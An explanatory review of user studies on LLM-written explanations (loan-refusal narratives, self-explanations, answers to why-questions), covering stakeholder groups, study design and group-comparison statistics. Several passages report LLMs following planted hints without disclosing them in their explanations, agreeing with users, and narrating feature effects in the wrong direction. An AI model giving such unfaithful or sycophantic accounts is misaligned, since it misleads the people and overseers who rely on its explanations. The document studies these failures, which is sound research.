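# How user studies evaluate explanations written by language models across stakeholder groups

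## What LLM-generated explanations are, who reads them and what studies ask

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned to write text from very large amounts of existing text. People now ask LLMs to explain why another computer model refused a loan, why the LLM itself picked one answer over another, or why leaves change colour in autumn. In a user study, researchers show such explanations to participants and record what participants think of them, learn from them or do next. These studies belong to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to humans.

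### Three kinds of explanation

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) uses German loan records from the 1970s to build a case in which a bank's statistical model rejects a loan application. An LLM, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote to the applicant to explain the decision. The letter gave the likelihood of credit risk as 70%. The factor that counted most against the applicant was the loan's length of 48 months, compared with an average of around 18 for approved applicants. The next was a checking account balance between 0 and 200 marks. The applicant's credit history counted in their favour.

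Claude had no part in the refusal. It worked from a feature attribution, a set of numbers that measure how much each input (or "feature") moved another model's prediction. An LLM's prose version of those numbers is called a narrated attribution.

The dominant attribution method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which takes from game theory a rule for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. For one feature, say the length of the loan, SHAP compares the model's prediction with and without that feature, repeats the comparison for every possible combination of the other features, and takes a weighted average of the differences. The results add up to the prediction:

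$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for this applicant, $\phi_0$ is a base value (the model's average prediction) and each $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of one feature. In a hypothetical case where the average risk is 40% and this applicant's is 70%, the SHAP values would sum to +30 points, perhaps +18 for the loan's length, +15 for the account balance, −6 for credit history and +3 for everything else. The sign shows whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, and features are ranked by the absolute size of their values. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions near a single case.

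A SHAP value shows that the loan's length raised the risk score, but not why the model treats long loans that way or whether long loans cause default. If a narrated attribution gives such a reason, the LLM added it.

In a self-explanation, an LLM gives reasons for its own answer. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three LLMs questions about Wikipedia passages and collected their reasons. One reason was that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine founded in 1263, not an Office of Eastern Medicine. An LLM can write a self-explanation after its answer, as a justification, or before it, as step-by-step reasoning called a chain of thought.

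The remaining kind of explanation answers a "why" question about the world. *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) collects 13,392 of these questions, such as "Why is the sky blue?" A high-school student might be satisfied with the answer that sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules, while a physics graduate might want to know that the scattering varies with the inverse fourth power of the wavelength.

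Researchers can check a narrated attribution against its table of SHAP values and an answer about the sky against physics, but they have no comparable record readily available for checking a self-explanation.

### Who reads them

*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) divides the audience for explanations of AI systems into five stakeholder groups: developers and researchers; owners, such as managers and executives; regulators; domain experts, such as doctors and bankers; and end users and wider society, including patients and bank customers.

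Each would read an explanation of the refused loan for a different purpose. A developer looks for a fault in the model. A manager is accountable for the system's decisions, and a regulator checks whether the refusal was lawful. A loan officer must decide whether to uphold it. The applicant wants to know whether it was fair and what to change before applying again. The European Union's AI Act gives people in the applicant's position a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role in the decision.

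These differences also appear in reports from practice. In the bank deployment described in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), analysts looking for money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to move money) found SHAP charts slow to interpret. LLM narratives helped them form a quicker first impression of whether an alert deserved investigation. In the evaluation for *ContextualSHAP* (2025), doctors could already read the charts and wanted any added text kept short, while laypeople benefited most from text that put the chart in context.

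An LLM that is told who the reader is may still write an explanation that doesn't suit them. Joshi and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write answers for three levels of education, then asked people playing the part of educators to guess the intended level. They guessed correctly about half the time, compared with 79% of the time for answers the researchers had picked from the web. Newer models may do better, but the prompt alone doesn't show whether an explanation suits its readers.

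### Acceptance, comprehension and preference

Studies mainly measure these readers' acceptance, comprehension and preference. Acceptance is willingness to endorse or use an explanation, or to act on the output it explains. A reader may do one without the other (an applicant may find the letter convincing and still appeal), so a study has to specify which one it measured. Comprehension can mean perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand, or tested comprehension, which is how well they answer questions that have a correct answer. Preference is which of two or more explanations a person chooses or ranks higher.

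*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to narrate the SHAP values for another refused loan from the same German records. The applicant was an unemployed 27-year-old who wanted 750 marks for education. The story is fluent and correctly puts the overdrawn account and the unemployment near the centre, but it describes the applicant as living in their own house, while the data table lists them as renting. A reader could find this story convincing, prefer it to a chart of SHAP values, and still get a question about the applicant's housing wrong.

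The same researchers gave 68 laypeople a set of credit decisions, half with a story and half with a SHAP chart. On likeliness to use, 85.3% preferred the stories. Tested comprehension depended on the question:

| Task | Story | SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best one-sentence summary of the decision | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Pick the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the credit decision (share agreeing with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

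The gap in the second row could be due to chance, and the third row shows no gap. People liked the stories far more, and the stories conveyed the gist far better, but people were no more inclined to make the same decision as the model. Although 72.1% also favoured the stories for speed, answering from them took 10.6% longer on average.

Results depend on which group is asked as well as which outcome is measured. In two other surveys by Martens and colleagues, 92.2% of lay responses about likelihood of using the stories were favourable. Among 36 data scientists, the figure was 61.1% for use in their own work and 83.3% for explaining a model to a general audience. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions beyond the facts.

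The gap between how well people feel they understand and how well they do when tested predates LLM explanations. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations increased people's sense of understanding but had mixed effects on their test performance.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the explained model did, and plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) credits this distinction to a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg.

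When an LLM narrates an attribution, researchers can measure the text's faithfulness to the SHAP values directly. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked whether five LLMs gave each feature the right direction of influence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 98.6% of features and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, the LLM presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the adverse decision. For instance, having no checking account counted in applicants' favour in the German data, but it sounds like a disadvantage, and GPT-4o-mini never described it correctly. The researchers call such statements plausible falsehoods.

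These errors show why readers' ratings alone cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. Readers who see only the letter can judge it only by what they already believe about borrowers. The errors make the letter fit those beliefs better, so readers may well rate the false version higher than the accurate one.

Self-explanations pose the same problem, but there is no table of correct values to check them against. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 100 medical exam questions and planted hints in some of the prompts. When the hint pointed to a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did, an omission that readers could not have detected from the explanation alone.

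In another test, Afolabi and colleagues blanked out one stated reasoning step at a time, which changed the answer in only about 10% of cases. This is weaker evidence than the hints, because a model might have used the step the first time and then recovered it from the remaining steps or from general medical knowledge.

In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful. They argue that an LLM writes its explanation by the same process that produced the answer, with no access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, and LLMs tend to agree with their users. They are equally doubtful about the usual tests of faithfulness, which often delete part of the input and check whether the answer changes. The results can mislead because an LLM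 may be answering from what it learned in training, or reacting to something as trivial as a missing comma. On this view, the evidence of unfaithfulness is also unreliable, so the faithfulness of self-explanations remains uncertain.

Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a plausibility rating depends on the rater's expertise. Technical terms in an explanation of a diagnosis may convince a layperson, while a doctor would notice flawed reasoning or an invented fact. Averaging the two ratings hides this disagreement. Medical training helps a doctor judge whether the explanation is medically sound, but not whether it describes how the model reached its diagnosis.

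Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act. They concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so unfaithfulness remains a problem.

Some self-explanations carry information about the model. Hong and Roth measured whether an explanation helped a reader predict the model's answer to a follow-up question, using another LLM, GPT-5-mini, as the reader. Chains of thought raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, and justifications written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. Part of the gain from chains of thought came from facts about the passage, since one model's chain of thought also helped predict other models' answers. Fluency made little difference, as a stiff template quoting the most influential sentence added 10 to 17 points and an LLM's smoother rewriting of attributed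 evidence added about 2. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contains a similar warning about human raters, that plausibility and measured faithfulness need not improve together.

### How often researchers test with people

The usual way of classifying these evaluations predates LLM-written explanations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides them by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or work out what would have to change to get a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores an explanation by a formal proxy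 for quality, such as how few features it uses. It is the cheapest, and Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model under study.

The laypeople in the credit survey by Martens and colleagues played the role of bank employees, which makes that study human-grounded. The money-mule analysts were real users doing their own work, but the evidence from them was self-reported speed. LLMs have also made it easier to run studies without people. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gathered 2,730 judgments on predictions of household energy use and found that narrated attributions did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. Every judgment came from an LLM simulating a non-expert reader, so it is unclear whether the result holds for humans.

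Few papers on explainable AI test explanations with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human evaluation. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a human study.

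The count is probably too low because it relies on keyword searches. The search included phrases such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" and "user feedback", but not "user study" or "participants", so it missed papers whose abstracts used only those terms. Suh and colleagues also excluded reviews, workshop papers and work in other languages. They respond that even if the count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which had evaluated with users. The two pools of papers differ, which may explain some of the gap between 0.7% and 20%. The Scopus total, for example, includes scientific work that uses explanations to make discoveries. By either figure, most papers did not evaluate with users.

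Human studies can also be poorly designed or reported. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. In many, college students judged systems meant for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts, and many did not describe the participants' expertise or relationship to the authors.

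## Defining and comparing stakeholder groups

Researchers who compare "experts" with "lay users" have to sort people by something they can record, such as a job title, a degree, a test score or an answer on a form. Each of these puts some people in the wrong group, which can hide a real difference between the groups or produce one that has another cause. These errors are harder to spot than mismatches that are obvious from the methods section, such as college students judging a system meant for pilots.

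### How researchers form groups

Job role is the easiest stakeholder attribute to record. In *Looking Through the Deep Glasses*, Spitzer, Celis and colleagues (2024) recruited eleven employees of an industrial company that used a model to predict the cost of polymer products. They classed the five who worked in AI, machine learning and data science as AI experts, and the six from sales, management and other business areas as domain experts. These labels may fit most of the eleven, but a data scientist who has spent years on the forecasts may know why a polymer gets more expensive when a department manager does not.

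*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) proposes describing people by what they know instead. It separates formal, instrumental and personal knowledge (roughly, what people learn from study, from working with tools and from their own lives). People can have each type about machine learning, about the domain the data come from, or about the setting in which they meet the system. In the refused loan case, the loan officer has formal knowledge of credit, but the applicant may know far more about living on a seasonal wage, which the labels "expert" and "layperson" would leave out.

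Researchers often judge domain knowledge by professional credentials. Afolabi and colleagues had five licensed physicians rate LLM answers to health questions from an online forum, and excluded medical students to separate experts clearly from non-experts. The five were mostly residents, and their specialties included general practice, dermatology, radiology and anaesthetics. One of the forum posts was about gynaecological symptoms, which are outside a radiologist's specialty, although a radiologist knows much more medicine than a layperson.

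Education is another common criterion. Joshi and colleagues sorted participants by the highest level they had completed, using filters on Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies. Their elementary-school group was meant to represent schooling up to about the fourth grade in the US. It consisted of adults with no formal qualifications, but someone who left high school a month before graduating would also pass that filter. Their "physics" graduates could hold a graduate degree in any natural science, including botany.

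The filters also made the groups differ in ways unrelated to education. The high-school group had to be aged 18 to 24, and the other groups had no age limit. The elementary and high-school groups needed at least 1,000 previous submissions on the site and at least a 98% approval rate, while the graduates needed neither. If high-school participants and physics graduates rate an explanation differently, age or practice at taking surveys could be the reason.

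Many researchers measure AI knowledge by asking people how much they know. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared such self-ratings with test scores for 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The teachers rated statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", then answered 25 multiple-choice questions. One question asked which classroom task suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The self-ratings bore little relation to the scores. Some teachers overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so researchers can't correct the self-ratings by lowering them all.

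Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, gathered three other correlations between self-rated and tested AI literacy: 0.04 among 514 adults, 0.05 among 2,131 and 0.21 among 120. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Suppose a researcher calls everyone above the median self-rating "AI-literate". If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the share of people whom a test would put in the same half is

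$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

where $r$ is the correlation. For $r = 0.05$ this gives 52%, and for $r = 0.21$ it gives 57%. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

All three correlations come from one research programme and rely on versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, and Verí points out that the published figures for the largest sample are slightly inconsistent. But *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), the source of the 0.04, cites earlier research that found the same general pattern, with what people think they know often only weakly related to what they do know. Self-reports may be more accurate at the extremes, since people who have never written code probably know they haven't.

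Studies can use a short test of skill instead of relying on self-reports, but the test needs checking too. *Do you really code?* (2021) tried 16 screening questions on 249 people, including programmers whose skill had been verified, non-programmers, and crowd workers who did or didn't claim to program. It recommends only six of the questions, and notes that some people who wrongly claim to program aren't lying but have a different idea of what programming is.

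### Testing whether groups differ

To show that two stakeholder groups differ, researchers have to ask both groups the same questions about the same explanations and test the difference between the groups directly. In many comparisons, researchers skip the direct test and infer a difference from a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in the other.

Here is a hypothetical case. Of 40 laypeople, 28 (70%) prefer an LLM's explanation to a chart, and of 40 doctors, 25 (62.5%) do. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if people had no preference, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. For the laypeople p is 0.02, and for the doctors it is 0.15. It is tempting to report that laypeople prefer the LLM's text and doctors don't. The appropriate test compares the two shares with each other:

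$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares in the two groups, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes, and $\bar{p}$ is the share in both groups combined. The result is $z = 0.71$, with a p-value of 0.48. If doctors and laypeople had identical preferences, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time.

A difference in sample size alone can make two stakeholder groups seem to disagree. If 65% of 200 laypeople and 65% of 20 doctors prefer the LLM's text, the preference is highly statistically significant for the laypeople but not significant for the doctors.

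Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, ran both kinds of test, so their results show how far the two can diverge. Their explanations predate LLMs, which makes the study more useful for its method than for its verdict on any kind of text. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food. All three made identical moves and differed only in what they displayed:

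- One gave reasons in everyday language, written by a neural machine translation system.
- One stated its action in a fixed phrase, such as "I will move right".
- One showed unlabelled numbers, which were the program's estimates of how good each possible move was.

The researchers formed their groups more carefully than most. The 96 people with an AI background were undergraduates on an AI course who scored at least 4 out of 5 on a knowledge test and reported at least some knowledge of AI. The 83 people without an AI background came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and had to report no knowledge of AI or programming and no AI classes. The groups were similar in age and education. Everyone ranked the three robots on the same five qualities, with no ties.

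The table gives the direct comparison as odds ratios. A value of 2 means people without an AI background had twice the odds of giving the robot a higher rank, and a value below 1 means the AI students tended to rank it higher. Asterisks mark p-values below 0.05.

| Quality | Reasons | Plain statements | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | 0.97 | 2.00* | 0.49* |
| Friendliness | 0.28 | 2.83* | 0.44 |
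| Intelligence | 0.72 | 1.96* | 0.65 |
| Deserves a second chance | 1.37 | 1.97* | 0.38* |
| Understandability | 0.66 | 3.09* | 0.11* |

In the confidence rankings, for example, the AI students clearly ranked the robot that gave reasons above the one that made plain statements (p < 0.001), while the other group showed no clear preference between them (p = 0.36). The groups differed because the students ranked the plain statements lower than the other group did. Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons almost identically (odds ratio 0.97), so the within-group results don't show that AI students care more about reasons.

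On intelligence, too, the students ranked the numbers above the plain statements, while the other group had no preference. Ehsan and colleagues took this as a sign that the students were more drawn to numbers. But the groups differed significantly only in how they ranked the plain statements on intelligence (p = 0.03), not in how they ranked the numbers (p = 0.18). The evidence that the students were especially drawn to numbers is stronger for confidence, second chances and understandability. Even on those measures, the robots' rankings aren't independent, because in a forced ranking, moving one robot down moves another up.

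Fifteen comparisons may also produce one or two p-values below 0.05 by chance. Holm's correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The smallest of the fifteen p-values is 0.005, which becomes 0.075, so no single cell in the table would be significant at 0.05. The evidence for differences over all five qualities combined is much stronger (p < 0.001 for both the plain statements and the numbers).

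*Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) compared how people with more and less experience rated software requirements that an LLM had reworded. Both groups answered the same four questions. More experienced people seemed to see a bigger gain in readability (p = 0.045), but the difference was not significant after correction for four tests (p = 0.18).

Finding no difference between groups is also weak evidence that they are alike. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), 18 computer science undergraduates used a system that explains the inner workings of language models. Their experience with LLMs did not correlate significantly with how many questions they answered correctly (r = 0.30, p = 0.23). But they all studied the same subject, and those with intermediate experience already got 98% right, which left the experts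 almost no room to do better.

The Karlsruhe study by Spitzer and colleagues has no test of the difference. In February 2024, its eleven participants questioned two versions of a chatbot about the cost predictions. Both used the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. One received the full analysis of the prediction model in its prompt, and the other looked up parts of the analysis as needed. The AI experts were slightly more satisfied with the version that looked things up (70% against 66%), and the domain experts with the version given the full analysis (68% against 64%).

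The researchers suggest that AI experts may value detail about the model while domain experts want an overview. That is plausible, but the study had far too few people to compare groups. It included only five AI experts, and that group's four-point gap would have disappeared if one of them had rated the look-up version one step lower throughout.

### Judging for oneself and for others

Participants can judge whether an explanation helps them or whether it would help someone else. In a paper first released in 2023, Martens and colleagues asked data scientists to do both for stories GPT-4 wrote to explain a model's predictions. One story explained a prediction that a secondary-school student would fail mathematics by citing past failures, frequent absences and an active social life. Participants said whether the story was a convincing interpretation of the prediction and rated statements about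 ease, confidence, speed and likelihood of use.

The lay readers came from Mechanical Turk. The data scientists came from the researchers' own network, outside their research group, and received no reward. Of 70 lay respondents, the researchers kept the 66 who finished the survey and passed an attention check. Of 49 data scientists who finished, 36 passed. These 36 were attentive volunteers with ties to the researchers, so they may have judged the stories more favorably than data scientists in general would.

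| Share who agreed | Lay readers, for themselves | Data scientists, for themselves | Data scientists, for a general audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story is convincing | 93.2% | 77.8% | not reported |
| Easy to interpret | 92.4% | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| More confident in understanding | 79.7% | 38.9% | 91.7% |
| Faster to understand | 87.5% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| Likely to use | 92.2% | 61.1% | 83.3% |

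Martens and colleagues tested whether each percentage was significant on its own, but did not test whether lay readers and data scientists differed. A rough calculation from the published figures, counting each person once, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference in convincingness and a far smaller one for the difference in confidence, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either.

It is harder to attribute the gaps to expertise because the two groups saw different materials. The data scientists had the SHAP plot and values alongside the story, while the lay readers had only the story and the applicant's or student's details. Both groups rated whether they felt more confident with the stories than without them, but lay readers were comparing the stories with no explanation, and data scientists were comparing them with a chart they could probably read. Six of the data scientists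 saw little added value in the stories because the plots and tables already contained the same information. A fairer test would have given the chart to both groups or to neither.

The two data-scientist columns don't have this problem, because the same people answered about the same material. Only 38.9% said the stories raised their own confidence, but 91.7% expected them to raise a lay reader's. If a researcher asked data scientists "Is this a good explanation?" without specifying for whom, the answer could depend on which reader they had in mind.

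The data scientists' expectations for lay readers came within two percentage points of what those readers reported on ease and speed, but were 12 points too high on confidence. So the data scientists were decent judges of how the stories would be received, at least by this audience. However, they were predicting how readers would feel about the stories, not how well they would understand them.

The later quiz on credit decisions tested comprehension. Of the 75 laypeople invited, the researchers kept the 68 who finished and passed the attention check. The stories helped them pick the right summary. They also helped them predict how a change in two features would affect the decision (64.7% correct, against 48.5% with a chart). No data scientists took the quiz, so the results can't show whether the stories help one group's comprehension more than the other's.

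Joshi and colleagues (2025) split the two kinds of judgement between two studies, both using explanations from a June 2023 version of GPT-4. In the educator study, three people guessed whether each answer was meant for elementary school, high school or graduate school, and the majority decided. The result matched the intended level for about half of GPT-4's answers and 79% of the web texts, while random guessing would give 33%. GPT-4's answers covered 400 questions, but the web texts covered only 40.

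These participants judged most of GPT-4's answers to be at high-school level. One answer about blood types, meant for someone with an elementary education, mentioned antigens and molecules, and the majority placed it at high school. The "educators" were ordinary Prolific users with at least a high-school education, so the study shows how adults in general, rather than teachers, imagine a reader at each level. The comparison also somewhat favours the web texts. The researchers took graduate-level explanations from journals and research papers, and elementary ones from a forum for simple explanations, and the style of a journal article makes its level easy to recognise.

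In the learner study, each participant saw a question with an explanation at a random level and said whether the explanation introduced a concept that was new to them. If it didn't, they got a harder version. If it did, they said whether the new concept connected to something they already knew. If it connected, the explanation counted as informative. Otherwise, they got an easier version. Five people from each educational background answered each of 40 questions.

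The researchers used only GPT-4 explanations that the educators had placed at the intended level, but the learners often disagreed with that placement. Among the physics graduates, only 19% of questions had an explanation that was both informative and written for their level. Across all groups, the web explanations were informative about 20% more often, in relative terms, than the GPT-4 explanations.

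Some of the graduates' low score reflects what they already knew. If even the graduate version contained nothing new, the participant had no more explanations to try, and the question counted as a failure even if the text was accurate and clear. But prior knowledge doesn't easily explain why GPT-4's texts did worse than the web texts with every group. Only a graduate can say whether a text contains anything new to them, even if an outsider can tell that it reads like graduate-level writing.

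Some studies fall between these approaches. *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (2026) hired three biologists, three game developers and three philosophers to rate explanations from Qwen 7B, a small open model. It instructed each rater to imagine that a member of their own profession had asked the question, and to rate how well the explanation suited that profession. This method draws on the raters' knowledge of their profession, but a philosopher's idea of what philosophers want may differ from what that philosopher would find useful.

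When an LLM plays the stakeholder, nobody in the group gives an opinion. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), simulated end users generally gave lower ratings than simulated developers and data scientists. Martens and colleagues found the reverse with people, but the two studies used different kinds of explanation.

### When each group answers different questions

In their medical study, Afolabi and colleagues asked each group only about what it was qualified to judge. They took 30 posts from the forum and collected one answer to each from three models released in 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5). Five physicians and ten laypeople then rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The physicians rated medical qualities and the laypeople rated how usable, clear and trustworthy the answers seemed, so the two groups had no question in common.

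| Question | Raters | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | Physicians | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Appropriate urgency | Physicians | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | Physicians | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Actionability | Laypeople | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
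| Ease of understanding | Laypeople | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Trustworthiness | Laypeople | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

The table doesn't really support Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion that the physicians told the models apart while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. The laypeople rated ChatGPT 0.71 points above Gemini on actionability, meaning whether the advice gives clear steps to take. That gap is wider than the one physicians saw in medical accuracy (0.54), and the physicians barely separated the models on logical consistency. How much a group distinguishes between models seems to depend heavily on the question, and the two groups answered different questions.

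The researchers also checked whether the two groups' ratings were correlated across the 30 posts. Laypeople tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate (correlation 0.47). For ChatGPT there was almost no such relationship (0.03), and laypeople tended to find its answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate or more complete (about −0.37 for each).

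The ChatGPT result has at least two possible explanations. Laypeople may struggle with answers that physicians would find clear, in which case the groups differ and a writer would produce separate versions for patients and doctors. Or thorough answers may be harder for everyone to understand, including the physicians, who were not asked about ease of understanding. In that case, a writer would edit the answer for all readers.

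Asking both groups one or two of the same questions would have helped to separate these readings. Physicians can rate ease of understanding and trustworthiness as readily as laypeople. Laypeople can also rate accuracy. Their ratings wouldn't establish whether an answer is correct, but they would show where the two groups disagree about the facts. The researchers could still have asked only the physicians the specialist questions about urgency and harm.

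## Building a fair comparison between explanations

Suppose people prefer an LLM's written explanation of why a loan was refused to a chart explaining the same decision. The written explanation may be clearer, but it may also be longer, be better written or contain a fact missing from the chart. To find out which mattered, researchers have to compare explanations that differ only in the feature they want to test.

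In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts that explained a model's predictions, once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Each time, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction. With the texts, perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points (from 3.61 to 3.96) and perceived trust by 0.26 (from 3.76 to 4.01, both rounded).

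Each outcome is a single self-report item, so the results cover perceived understanding but not tested comprehension. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) lists common criticisms of self-report scales, including bias and participants misreading the items. Truss and colleagues reply that people's ratings were fairly consistent across the seven charts (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was above 0.8 for both outcomes). This means the ratings weren't random, but they could still be consistently too high.

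### Choosing cases and fixing the texts

Truss and colleagues took their charts from published research in seven scenarios: job prediction, credit risk, heart attacks, bike rental, mortality, factory quality and faulty circuit boards. Perceived understanding rose in all seven, from 0.19 points for job prediction to 0.53 for circuit boards, and the average gain stayed between 0.32 and 0.38 when any one scenario was left out. But each scenario used a different type of chart, so the study can't show whether a large gain came from the chart or the topic.

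They also didn't compare correct predictions with incorrect ones, so it's unclear whether the extra trust was a good thing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had each participant judge four correct and four incorrect AI answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. If the AI had nearly always been right, people who accepted everything would have scored well whatever explanation they saw. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, which kept difficulty constant across conditions. The other four were chosen at random from the full set, so the results didn't depend on a few handpicked problems.

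An LLM can write a different explanation each time it gets the same prompt, so researchers usually generate the texts in advance and show everyone the same ones. Truss and colleagues had six models write about all seven charts, used LLM judges to grade the texts against answer keys, and showed participants the unedited texts from the model with the fewest errors. This procedure tests a good LLM with a carefully developed prompt, not what a typical user would get. In an earlier run with 63 people and texts by the older GPT-4o, the gains were 0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust, so they don't seem to depend on one model.

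### What to compare the text with

The baseline determines what question the study can answer. The table illustrates five baselines for the refused loan, using invented wording and numbers.

| Baseline | What the reader sees | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | "Refused. Estimated risk: 70%." | Does the LLM's explanation have any effect? |
| Chart alone | Bars showing each feature's SHAP value | Does prose help people who have the chart? |
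| Template text | "Loan length raised the risk by 18 points. Account balance raised it by 15." | Is an LLM needed, or would fixed sentences do? |
| Human-written text | A letter from a loan officer | Does the LLM write as well as a person? |
| Placebo text | "The system considered your loan, account and credit history to reach this result." | Do people respond to the content, or just to getting an explanation? |

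*Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) recommends including a condition with no explanation when it's unclear whether explanations affect the outcome. Once researchers know that explanations have an effect, they can vary the content. A no-explanation baseline can also reveal harm. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding explanations to an LLM's answers made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

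Truss and colleagues compared a chart plus text with the chart alone. Alongside the chart, the baseline gave only a description of the scenario, the origin of the data and the name of the chart type. It kept the original feature labels and had no instructions for reading the chart, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's texts had a section headed "How to Read It". A person could have written such instructions once for each chart type, and they might have produced much of the same gain. A condition with these template instructions would have tested this. The researchers also had explanations written by experts, which they used to choose their prompt but didn't show to participants.

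The quality of a human-written baseline depends on its writer, and researchers have to be sure that a human wrote it. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, used abstracts of machine-learning papers from October 2019 to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. They compared these with abstracts that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had written from the full papers, and with its edits of the human originals. The 69 readers, all with some background in the field, rated the edited versions highest and the fully generated ones lowest. Without the edited versions, the human abstracts would have looked like the best available.

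Placebo texts resemble explanations but contain no useful information. The idea comes from a 1978 psychology experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people accepted empty excuses for small inconveniences. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) applied it to the choice of when to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. The 189 participants practised on ten invented cases and saw the best claiming age after each attempt. A third also got a real explanation, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third got a placebo, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The rest got neither.

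On ten new cases without help, people who had read real explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those who had read placebo explanations and 2.87 for those who had read none. The difference between the real and placebo groups was significant (p = 0.003), but these two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations. The evidence that real explanations are better than none is weaker, because the difference was significant for the bonus participants earned (p = 0.04) but not for their average error (p = 0.07).

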